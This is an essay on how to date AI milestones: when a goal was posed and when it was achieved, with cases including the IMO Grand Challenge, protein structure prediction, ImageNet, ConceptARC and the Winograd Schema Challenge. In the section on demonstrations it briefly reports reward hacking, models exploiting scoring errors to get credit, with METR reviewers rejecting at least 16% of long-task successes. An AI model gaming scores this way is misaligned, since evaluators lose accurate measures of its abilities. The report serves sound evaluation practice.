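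Some entrants did use Lean in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance solved four. Harmonic's system was proprietary, and ByteDance's four solutions were not enough for gold.

The same conditions are harder to apply to newer systems. In January 2026, Junqi Liu announced an open-source agent that proves theorems in Lean, in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*. The agent's code is public, but it depends on the closed commercial models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. Selsam had explained that the original rule covered the entire system, so releasing only the agent's code would not be enough.

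*Magenta* (2026) describes an attempt at the 2026 problems in which the system wrote its own Lean version of each. The developers therefore needed a further check that the Lean version and its proof matched the original problem and the full informal solution. They also had an AI model and a former medallist mark the solutions. Neither step is needed under the 2019 rules, because the system is given the Lean statement and Lean does the marking.

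The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that AI systems achieved perfect scores in the same contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. A perfect score establishes the level of performance, but not whether the systems met the requirements for Lean and open source.

The compiler now has two durations. "An AI earns a gold-medal score at the IMO" took six years, from 2019 to 2025. None of the systems above met every written condition, so unless some other entry qualifies, the full challenge is still unmet after more than seven years and its duration is censored.

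The founders disagreed about which of these was the goal. In May 2021, Selsam wrote in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a thread that Rute (2021) began, that the committee would probably agree the challenge had been met if a team won in ordinary language. Selsam also expected to relax the open-source rule if the winning model were, for example, one organisation's billion-dollar system. After the 2025 results, some people in *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion that Thaman (2025) opened, suggested dropping both conditions. Thaman objected that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Buzzard said the intent had "absolutely" been to demand open-source methods and computer-checked proofs.

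Both accounts are credible because people had different reasons for supporting the challenge. Selsam wanted a test that would guide AI research, while Buzzard wanted to promote proof-checking software. Selsam's remarks are some evidence because he made them four years before the result. But he was guessing how the committee would rule, and the published conditions had not changed. A careful compiler would therefore list two milestones, one for winning the medal and one for meeting the full rules.

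Others wrote the same ambition down differently. The AIMO Prize, a competition for mathematical AI, requires models to read problems in the form human contestants see and to write solutions that experts can grade. This is nearly the reverse of the Grand Challenge's first condition. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median forecast of 2026. The closed models of 2025 do not meet its open-source requirement, though a headline saying "AI wins maths gold" would make it seem that they do.

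### How expert surveys word their milestones

Surveys of AI researchers are a convenient source of goals with fixed wording and a known date. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, which defined the goal as machines, taken together, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

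The 2019 definition is easier to meet. It leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks, replaces "human workers" with the median worker and drops the condition on cost. Yet the forecasts were almost the same, with even odds by 2058 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people who had answered the 2016 wording to answer it again. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. In 2019, the two wordings gave dates 16 years apart. That gap may come from the definitions, the small size of the group or differences between the people asked. A compiler shouldn't record both definitions as a single goal called "human-level AI".

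Some of the narrower milestones in these surveys are easier to judge than others. The 2016 list included matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Numina-Lean-Agent has since met that milestone, because it solved all 12 problems from the 2025 contest and the survey wording set no time limit.

Another item on the 2016 list was for AI to prove theorems fit for top journals, routinely and without help, and also to come up with the theorems. Whether AI has done this is still open to dispute. The unit distance proof meets the quality standard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems, and Liu judges that many would be publishable in top journals if correct. Producing this many looks routine, although about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. But a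 model working through a collection of problems is not coming up with its own theorems, so a compiler has to decide whether doing so is an essential part of the goal.

The 2016 survey asked when AI would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. AI Impacts gives a date for high professional play, which is a lower standard, so using that date for the survey milestone would make the duration too short.

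Some survey goals use public success as a substitute for quality. One is an AI-written *New York Times* bestselling novel, for which the researchers' forecast moved from 2059 to 2034 between the two surveys. A bestseller list is easy to check, but it measures sales. A poor novel could make the list because readers are curious about a machine author, and a good one might not sell. The short form of the milestone also leaves open how much a human editor may rewrite.

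### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

Supporters of AI often complain that critics move the goalposts by demanding something harder whenever a machine reaches an old goal. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, few people thought that machines had come close to a human mind. Critics reply that the old goal was easy to check but turned out to be a poor proxy, because a machine could reach it without the ability it was meant to test.

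The Riemann proof restarted this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that over three decades people had named this result in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Marcus called the proof amazing but denied that it showed AGI had arrived, because it had needed a brilliant mathematician's guidance. They disagree about what the milestone means, but both can accept November 2026 as its date. A critic moves the goalposts of the milestone itself only by accepting the proof as valid and still denying that the milestone was reached.

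Supporters can change a goal after the fact too, by dropping a condition that their system failed to meet. Waiving the Lean and open-source rules after the 2025 results, as was proposed, would have made an unmet goal count as achieved in six years.

Two questions help to tell a moved goalpost from a poor proxy:

1. Before the result, did anyone put on record what the goal was meant to show, or what kind of success would be misleading?
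2. Can the objector now name a specific task that tests the same ability, that the system fails, and that would satisfy them if a system passed it?

If both answers are yes, the original wording was probably a poor proxy. If both are no, the objector has changed the goal after the fact. If they differ, the compiler should keep the achievement date and note the objection.

Selsam's comments on the IMO are an example of an objection that passes the first question. In 2019, long before any system came close, Selsam said that a gold medal won with incomprehensible low-level proofs would be "more a quirk of the test than progress in AI". A critic could have cited this against a brute-force winner without being suspected of moving the goalposts. The objection doesn't apply to the 2025 models, because the graders could read their proofs.

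Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a different objection, that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The article's author had set out before the contest what it might reveal, so the objection wasn't invented afterwards. Critics could also point to the sixth problem as a specific task the models had failed. The objection weakens the gold medal as evidence of new ability, but it doesn't change the date, because the goal was the medal and the models scored enough points for it.

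Marcus's point about guidance also suggests a checkable task, in which a system gets only the statement of a comparably hard problem and must find a proof. Before the result, Simon and Newell wrote that a computer would discover the theorem, but they did not say whether a mathematician could help. Anyone compiling dates who is interested in unaided work should state in the goal that no human may help, and apply that condition to every candidate, including the four-colour theorem.

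If an objection is valid, the compiler keeps the original milestone and its date, and adds the revised goal as a separate milestone with its own posing date. The same applies to terms whose meaning has shifted, such as "self-driving". Replacing the old goal would remove a real success from the set, and reusing its posing date would make a goal first posed in 2025 appear to date from 2019.

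## Choosing the date on which the goal was posed

After settling the wording, the compiler needs to choose the event that marks when the goal was posed. This can be when someone imagines the goal, proposes a way to reach it, builds a first version, gets steady funding to work on it, or sets a benchmark or prize. These events usually happen in that order, so choosing a later one shortens the duration and also changes what kind of wait it measures.

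### Five ways to start the clock

A duration that starts when someone first imagined the goal measures how long people have wanted it, including the decades when nobody could build it. But this start date has no natural limit, because the more vaguely the compiler describes the goal, the older the remarks that seem to fit. The Roots of Progress' *Epistemic standards*, an essay on the history of technology, gives the example of Hero's engine, a small steam-driven turbine from antiquity. If any engine that uses steam counts, the steam engine dates to the first century. But Hero's device was far too weak for practical work. According to an analysis cited in the essay, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque.

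A technical proposal describes how to reach the goal in enough detail for other people to criticise the plan or try it. Dating the goal from such a proposal measures how long a field took to get from a plan to a result, which is closer to what a forecaster of research wants to know. But the plan may have little to do with the eventual success, and someone who knows which method worked will tend to pick the proposal that resembles it.

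Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* shows how much the starting date depends on whether one counts from the algorithm or the data. The essay dates both for six well-known AI successes. On average, success came about 18 years after the algorithm was published but less than three years after the data became available. For Deep Blue, the gaps were 14 years and six. The essay suggests that a lack of data may have held AI back. Another explanation is that people often assemble the data when they are about to attempt the task, as Google did for a translation system in 2005, using text gathered that same year. Neither gap measures the time from posing a milestone to achieving it, since people wanted machines that could translate or play champion-level chess long before the algorithms or the data existed.

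Starting with the first working attempt is practical because machines and programs leave records. But this measures only the time from barely working to good enough, and omits the wait for the first version, which may have been the hardest part. Davidson's list has this problem where it starts solar power with a working panel. What counts as "working" is also unclear when a person does part of the job.

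For a forecast based on years of trying, such as Davidson's, the best starting date is when a sustained, funded effort began, because years when nobody works on a goal are little evidence of how hard it is. But research fields grow gradually, so the compiler has to choose a threshold, such as the first year in which three funded groups were working on the goal. Funders also prefer goals that look promising, so this date may come after other people have solved much of the problem. The compiler also has to decide whether to count the whole field's effort or only that of whoever achieved the goal.

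A benchmark or prize has a launch date and written rules, so two people compiling dates will nearly always agree on when it began. Counting from the launch date leaves out the time it took to make the goal measurable. In chess, that choice alone shortens the wait for Deep Blue's match win from 40 years to 17.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring it in the laboratory can take years, while reading the amino acid sequence is much easier. The milestone is a computer program that predicts the shape from the sequence about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it.

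The achievement date here is November 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won the fourteenth round of the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). Entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have just measured or are still measuring, and have not published. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives the program's median score as 92.4 out of 100. CASP co-founder John Moult regards a score of about 90 as competitive with laboratory methods.

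The date on which the goal was posed is harder to choose. In 1958 the crystallographer John Kendrew and colleagues published the first structure of a globular protein, myoglobin. The structure was surprisingly irregular, and they hoped that the principles behind it would emerge later. *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) traces the folding problem to this result. But Kendrew's group hoped to explain the structure, and had not yet set the goal of predicting structures.

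In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and three colleagues reported that the protein ribonuclease, after being unfolded, could refold by itself and work again. This suggested that its amino acid sequence held all the information needed to determine its shape. According to Brunori and Gianni (2022), in *An Outlook on the Complexity of Protein Morphogenesis in Health and Disease*, the paper's publication date, 15 September 1961, has come to be treated as the start of the protein folding problem.

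In his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the Structure of Proteins*, Kendrew (1962) argued that if the sequence alone determines the structure, people should be able to predict the structure from the sequence. He added that "in my view this day will not come soon". His group had already taken a preliminary look at myoglobin with this in mind and found the difficulties formidable. The lecture is the earliest clear statement of the goal among the candidates.

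The first computer attempts followed within a few years. *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (Levinthal, 1968) describes a system that displayed a protein on a screen and let a researcher push and pull parts of it while the program adjusted the atoms to pack closely. Starting from a sequence, Levinthal's group obtained a plausible structure for the protein cytochrome c, but had not shown that their proposed folding process was the only possible one. The program was built to help a person try out folding steps, so it counts as a working attempt only if the rule allows a lot of human help.

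Cyrus Levinthal's better-known statement comes from *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), a set of notes on one of his talks. He estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids could take about 10<sup>300</sup> different shapes. Yet real proteins fold within seconds, which leaves time to try about 10<sup>8</sup> shapes at most. He concluded that small stretches of the chain must fold first and guide the rest. Someone could solve this puzzle about how proteins fold without being able to predict any protein's structure. Levinthal also mentioned that his group had started thinking about the puzzle "several years ago", while trying to predict structures from sequences, so the attempts at prediction were older than the puzzle.

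Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1972), is almost entirely about laboratory experiments. He turned to prediction only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that new data and theory were "beginning to make more realistic the idea of the a priori prediction" of a protein's shape. He was describing an idea his audience already knew and research already under way.

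CASP began in 1994, and DeepMind started work on AlphaFold about four years before its 2020 success.

| Event | What it could count as | Years to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin structure (1958) | Source of the puzzle, with no goal of prediction | 62 |
| Ribonuclease paper (1961) | Reason to think prediction possible | 59 |
| Kendrew's lecture (1962) | First clear statement of the goal | 58 |
| Levinthal's screen models (1968) | Described method and early attempt | 52 |
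| Levinthal's talk (1969) | Statement of a different problem | 51 |
| Anfinsen's lecture (1972) | Latest date for the start of sustained research | 48 |
| First CASP contest (1994) | First benchmark | 26 |
| AlphaFold project (about 2016) | Start of the winner's own effort | 4 |

### What "50-year-old grand challenge" assumes

DeepMind announced that it had solved a "50-year-old grand challenge in biology". It rounded up from 48 years, counting from Anfinsen's lecture, which it credited with starting the effort to predict protein structure. Kendrew had stated the goal ten years before the lecture, and Levinthal's group had worked on it in between.

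*Researchers look back on scientific advances* (2012), the press release for an article by Dill and MacCallum, called protein folding a "50-year-old puzzle". Eight years later, DeepMind also described the problem as 50 years old. Dill and MacCallum tied their date to the 1962 Nobel Prize, while DeepMind tied its date to the 1972 prize. Prizes are easy to remember but are a poor guide to when anyone set a goal, because committees award them for work that is already finished.

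The phrase also treats several goals as one. Dill and MacCallum divide the folding problem into three questions: what physical forces turn a sequence into a shape, how proteins fold so fast, and whether a computer can predict the shape. AlphaFold answered the third question. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding*, published in 2022, describes prediction as possibly solved but the process of folding as still unexplained. Yet when Moult welcomed AlphaFold's result, he described the problem he had been stuck on for nearly 50 years as "how do proteins fold up". A compiler who takes those words as the milestone would record the duration as censored, at more than 50 years by 2022 if counted from Levinthal's talk.

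The year 2020 is a reasonable match for the narrower goal of 1962, because Kendrew's point was that nobody would need to measure the new protein by X-ray, and AlphaFold satisfies that. A strict reader could still say that the goal is unmet, because Kendrew spoke of predicting a structure from the amino acid sequence "alone". AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins, and DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures.

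Finally, "50-year-old" can mislead people into imagining 50 years of steady work. Moult recalled "so many stops and starts". According to Dill and MacCallum, the public archive of protein structures held about 1,600 entries in 1994, 19,000 in 2002 and more than 80,000 in 2012. They found that predictions improved quickly up to 2002 and more slowly afterwards. Someone who counts every year since 1972 as an equal chance of success includes many years when researchers had only a small part of the data AlphaFold learned from. Counting only DeepMind's four years misleads in the other direction, because the company could use decades of other people's measurements and methods.

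### Starting when the goal became feasible

Some historians of technology prefer to ignore the years when success was impossible. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* starts the clock once an invention is technically possible and someone would pay for it. For example, sailors needed telescopes to read flags at a distance, so the clock for flag-based messaging systems starts only when ships carried telescopes. This makes it less surprising that navies did not use such a simple idea until the late 1700s.

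Counting from when a goal became feasible measures how quickly people achieved it once they could. This duration can be far shorter than the time since the idea. Protein structure prediction took 18 years from when it became feasible if AlphaFold's method needed the 19,000 structures known in 2002, but only eight if it needed the 80,000 known in 2012. Nobody knows how many it needed, and fast enough chips or a suitable neural network design may have arrived even later.

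Feasibility dates also need a lot of evidence. The Roots of Progress considers the electronic computer a model case for showing that an invention could not have come earlier. There was strong military demand, people had built slower machines, and vacuum tubes made calculation about a thousand times faster. To show that something could have come earlier, a historian has to check every part and manufacturing process. The Roots of Progress had described an early forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood with iron tyres, both ancient materials, until a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer.

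In 2026 Brian Potter, a writer on the history of technology, used the AI model Claude to make such judgements for 190 inventions. Claude dated 166 of them, giving each an earliest plausible date and a later date by which it would have been straightforward. Of the 166, 64% appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the later date.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* takes the study as reassuring evidence that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, which existed by about 1880, so powered flight was feasible from the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew about 15 years later. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. But how reassuring the study is depends on the starting date. More than a third of the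 inventions took over 50 years from the earliest plausible date. About a quarter of all the inventions took over 50 years counted from when they were "plausible" but not from when they were "straightforward", and the difference between those words is a matter of opinion.

A model's dating has some advantages over a historian's. Claude could consider every invention under the same instructions, and Potter published the full prompt and output, so anyone can check the reasoning. But the model has information about when each invention appeared and what came just before it, so it may treat the last step in the actual history as necessary, which would make the wait look too short. It may also overlook a necessary precursor like the ball bearings, which would make the wait look too long. Marginal Revolution notes that closer study sometimes reveals a missing precursor and shows that an idea was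 less overdue than it first seemed.

No document can settle a feasibility date the way one can settle a publication date, so the individual dates are best used as leads for historians to check. The overall pattern is somewhat more trustworthy, provided the errors don't mostly run in one direction. Having historians date a random sample without seeing Claude's answers would be a good check, as would repeating the exercise with another model and a reworded prompt.

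A further problem for forecasting is that nobody can look back and see what an unmet goal needed, as a historian can with Potter's inventions, which all exist. General AI may already be feasible with today's computers, or it may depend on something nobody has discovered. To apply "within 50 years of becoming feasible", a forecaster has to decide when the 50 years start, and that requires the kind of theory about AI that the outside view was supposed to avoid.

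### Searching backwards from a success

To find when a goal was posed, people who compile milestones usually start with a famous success and look for early remarks about it. This backward search distorts a collection in two opposite ways.

A collection that starts from successes leaves out goals that nobody has achieved. The Roots of Progress similarly notes that inventions without a market rarely reach the history books. Since the missing goals include those that have taken longest, the collection makes goals look quicker to achieve than they are.

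Within each case, though, backward search tends to make the duration too long. An even older remark could always turn up, and more people look for one when the success is more famous. The searcher also knows what the goal became and may read that meaning into a vague sentence. To someone who has just heard about AlphaFold, Anfinsen's closing paragraph looks like the start of a long effort, but a reader in 1972 would have seen it as a brief comment on work in progress.

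These two errors may not cancel out, since one depends on how many goals failed and the other on how hard people searched. It is safer to search forwards, by taking a list of goals from a particular year, such as Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957 or the open problems in an old textbook, and following every item to the present. Failures then stay in the set as censored durations. A list shows only that a goal existed by that year, so the compiler still has to check whether anyone posed it earlier. The compiler should put the same effort into that check for every item, whether or not the goal was eventually met.

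### Remarks for old goals, benchmarks for new ones

Old AI goals often come from a speech or a technical paper because they had no standard test. For newer goals, a benchmark with an exact release date is often the most convenient source. In a collection that uses both, the time between posing a goal and achieving it will appear to get shorter even if progress did not speed up.

In a hypothetical example, each of four goals is achieved exactly 40 years after the first recorded remark about it. For each of the two newer goals, the compiler uses the release date of a benchmark, five years before the goal was achieved, as the date the goal was posed.

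| Goal | First remark | Benchmark | Achieved | Duration recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1950 | None | 1990 | 40 |
| B | 1960 | None | 2000 | 40 |
| C | 1975 | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
| D | 1985 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

A forecaster who sees only the last column will conclude that AI now reaches its goals eight times as fast.

A goal can be mentioned in a remark many years before a benchmark is set for it. A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad came six years after the Grand Challenge, and an important new theorem came 69 years after Simon and Newell's prediction, on the reading closest to research mathematics, yet the two successes were within a year of each other. The intervals differ partly because research is harder than a school contest, and partly because one is counted from a formal challenge and the other from a line in a talk.

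Benchmarks tend to come late because designers usually choose tasks that current models can partly do. If every model scores zero, the test can't be used to compare them. When the top models all reach similar high scores, researchers write a harder test, as Akhtar and colleagues observe. Their study also favoured reachable tests, since it included only benchmarks with recent results for several models. The oldest benchmark in their set was less than ten years old, so no duration counted from any of those release dates could yet exceed ten years.

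CASP is one exception to this tendency. It started 26 years before AlphaFold 2's success, when predicting protein structure from sequence was still far from reliable. Its organisers could set the test that early because some proteins resembled ones with known structures and were much easier to predict, so the contest could measure progress long before anyone solved the hard cases.

The time between posing an AI goal and achieving it may well be getting shorter. To find out, whoever compiles the list has to date every goal by the same kind of event and see whether the durations still shrink. If a goal has a benchmark, the benchmark's date can go in a separate column.

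### A rule for the posing date

A good general rule is to use the earliest public document that states the goal clearly enough for a stranger to recognise it as the same task, and that describes a method for achieving it or reports work towards it. This rules out vague remarks and mere wishes. In chess, it excludes Babbage, who sketched a mechanism only for noughts and crosses.

For protein structure prediction, the rule gives 1962, because Kendrew stated the goal that year and reported a preliminary look at it. Someone who thinks a preliminary look is too slight to count as work would choose 1968, the year of Levinthal's summary. The compiler should record the range 1962 to 1968, so the duration is 52 to 58 years. Neither date depends on Anfinsen's Nobel lecture or on how old DeepMind considered the problem.

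The compiler should also note when sustained work began and when the first benchmark appeared, if those dates are known. A forecaster can then choose the column that matches how they date the goal they are forecasting. Someone who dates general AI from the start of organised research in 1956 should compare it with past goals dated the same way, rather than from their first mention.

The rule works badly for goals that people dropped and later revived. Suppose one team works on a problem from 1970 to 1973 and gives up, and another takes it up in 2010 and succeeds in 2015. The duration is 45 years, but people worked on the problem for only eight of them. The compiler should keep the 45 years, since the goal went unmet for that long, and record the eight years of work separately. A forecast that assigns a chance of success to each year of effort should use the eight years. Often the records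 aren't detailed enough to separate the two figures. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in mould and its development into a drug by Howard Florey's laboratory, but a compiler can't tell from those dates alone how much of that time anyone spent on the problem.

Secret work causes the opposite error. If a company keeps a project private until it succeeds, the first public document may be the announcement of success, and the recorded duration is then zero. Torres's endgame machine also has a recorded duration of zero, because the earliest record of the goal is the machine that met it. The compiler should mark such cases as "posed no later than" the announcement and treat the duration as a minimum.

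Some goals exist only because of a test. One example is winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the first document that sets this goal for a computer may well be a formal challenge. If so, the date of the challenge is the correct posing date under the rule, but the time from posing to achievement will be short compared with that of broader goals such as proving new theorems. The compiler should label these goals as test-defined so that a forecaster can leave them out when estimating how long a broad ability will take.

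## Dating achievement by a demonstration or a test score

A demonstration or test score usually gives the earliest defensible date for when a milestone was achieved, because makers publicise a first success and researchers are quick to publish a record score. Somebody arranged the conditions of each demonstration or test, and the date means little until the compiler knows what they were.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

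The number of attempts matters most and is often the hardest thing to find out. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If its makers film all 20 and release only the best, the system will look to viewers as if it works. Many teams trying at once have the same effect. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a calculation that if ten programs guess at random on a small language test with two possible answers to each question, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best scores above 55%.

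The compiler should also ask who chose the conditions. The 1954 translation program worked on selected sentences, so its success was weak evidence that it could translate other Russian text. A film of a car completing a route chosen by the car's makers has the same weakness. By contrast, Deep Blue's opponent in 1997 was free to steer towards positions the machine might play badly.

A single run of one task can give a misleading impression of what a model can do, so it matters whether anyone repeated the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

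Repeated successes are stronger evidence of a high success rate than a single one. A system with success rate *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken run. That rate is 5% after one success, 74% after ten in a row and 95% after 59. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the makers report all of them.

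If anyone helped the system, for instance as a remote operator, the compiler should find out what they did and whether it would have failed without them.

Another problem is that recent AI models sometimes get credit without doing the task, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. Someone therefore has to check how the system got its score, as well as the score itself.

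### When one success is enough

A single success is enough to date a milestone that is a result, such as a proof or the solution to a particular problem. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture is valid however many other problems the model failed to solve, and it would still be valid if the model had needed ten thousand attempts. Failed attempts affect the cost and what a forecaster should infer about the model's general ability, but not the date of the achievement.

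One success isn't enough when the milestone is a skill, because a skill has to carry over to later attempts. Folding one shirt is enough to show that a robot has folded a shirt, but showing that robots can fold shirts requires a success rate over many shirts that the makers did not choose. The compiler can tell the two kinds of milestone apart by asking whether a later failure would cast doubt on the claim. It wouldn't undo a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it would count against a claim that AI reliably solves problems of that standard.

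For a skill, the first successful demonstration gives only the earliest possible achievement date. If no better evidence exists, the compiler can record the date as "no earlier than" that year.

### What goes into a parity date

Benchmark parity addresses some of these worries, because a test has many questions and everyone faces the same ones. The date still depends on the choice of test, the metric that turns answers into a score, the human baseline, and the threshold, meaning how far above or below the baseline the system must score.

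On ImageNet, the usual metric is top-5 accuracy. The system names five categories for each photograph, and the answer counts as correct if any of them is right. The choice of human baseline then moves the date by up to three years, as the figures from AI Impacts show:

| Human baseline | Human error | Year machines first did better, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (AlexNet, 15.3%) |
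| Best of the same five | 11% | 2014 (GoogLeNet, 6.7%) |
| Better of two trained annotators | 5.1% | 2015 (ResNet, 4.5%) |

The annotators had practised on several hundred images and learned many of the 1,000 categories. Nobody classifies ImageNet photographs for a living, so an expert might do better than they did, which would make the achievement date later.

The 2015 crossing is also less certain than it looks. The better annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so chance alone could have moved the measured error rate by about a percentage point in either direction. The annotator's true error rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%, a range that includes ResNet's 4.5%. Combining several networks lowered ResNet's error to 3.57% the same year, so 2015 is still a reasonable date, but it depends on the combined system.

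ConceptARC is a harder case, because two published human scores for the same test differ by 18 percentage points. Each of its 480 puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues gave people and machines three guesses at each puzzle and accepted any correct one. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports the human average as 91%, against 25% for GPT-4.

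*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) rescored unpublished data from the 2023 study, counting only first guesses, and the human score fell to 73%. It also gave OpenAI's o3 one guess per puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model and input | Score | Above 73%? | Above 91%? |
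|---|---|---|---|
| o3, grids as numbers | 77.1% | Yes | No |
| o3, grids as pictures | 29.2% at best | No | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.7% | Yes | No |

By 2025, models had passed people on ConceptARC when both were scored on first guesses, provided the models could read the grids as numbers. People's 91% score allowed three guesses, so it can't be fairly compared with o3's single-guess score, and Beger and colleagues did not report a three-guess score for o3. But people saw the grids as pictures, and on pictures o3 scored far below either human baseline. An entry that reads only "ConceptARC, human level, 2025" omits the number of guesses and the input format, either of which could reverse the result.

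Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, although the team couldn't classify another 19% of the human rules.

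With Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, but its score falls to about 55% if an answer counts only when the rule behind it is the intended one. Under the same criterion, the human score falls to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were good ones, so o3 had probably not passed people even when it read the grids as numbers.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

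In 1972 Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis on language understanding included a pair of sentences that differ by one word: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence." "They" means the councilmen if the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators if it is "advocated". Readers switch between the two meanings without noticing, apparently because they know something about councils and demonstrations.

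In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning such pairs into a test. The proposal appeared in print in 2011, and Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a fuller version in 2012. They meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because crude tricks had sometimes fooled the judges.

Organisers would pick one sentence from each pair at random and ask what the pronoun referred to. A program that ignored the changed word would give the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it would be right half the time. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they excluded a pair in which a racing car passed a school bus because it was going "so fast" or "so slow", since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

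Good pairs turned out to be hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, of which researchers often use the first 273. Scores stayed near chance for years and then rose very quickly:

| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 contest questions | 58% |
| 2018 | The full 285 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | The first 273 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The first 273 | 90.1% |

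The 2016 questions came from books and articles and were not paired. Most of the six entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new examples. The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the other three from Kocijan and colleagues. The 2019 systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar pronoun questions.

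*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* describes an accuracy of 90.1% as human-like. But Kocijan and colleagues put human accuracy at around 95%, so the machine made about twice as many errors as people. With 273 questions, chance could explain a gap of three or four points, but not quite five. A strict dating would therefore put parity after November 2019. Kocijan and colleagues, writing in 2022, considered human performance already reached, so 2019 to 2022 is a fair range.

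The duration also depends on which goal the compiler has in mind:

| Goal | Posed | Achieved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 90% on the schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| Match people on the schemas | 2011 | 2019–2022 | 8–11 |
| Have the common sense the schemas were meant to test | 1972 or earlier | Not by 2022, according to Kocijan and colleagues | At least 50 |

Winograd offered the sentences in 1972 as an illustration, not as a test. Counting from that year would add 39 years to the time between when the test was posed and when it was passed.

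Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors now accept that the challenge measured less than they had hoped, and write that solving Winograd schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the test would encourage clever brute-force techniques without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

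Later researchers found faults in the test. One group showed that simple word statistics could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner must have "it" repaired. "It" is easy to guess because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. This fault alone can't explain the 2019 result, because even if the best system got all 37 right, it still scored about 89% on the other 236.

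Another group blamed lenient scoring, remaining clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the models' training text. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. This is more damaging because it suggests that part of the 90% came from how the researchers ran the test.

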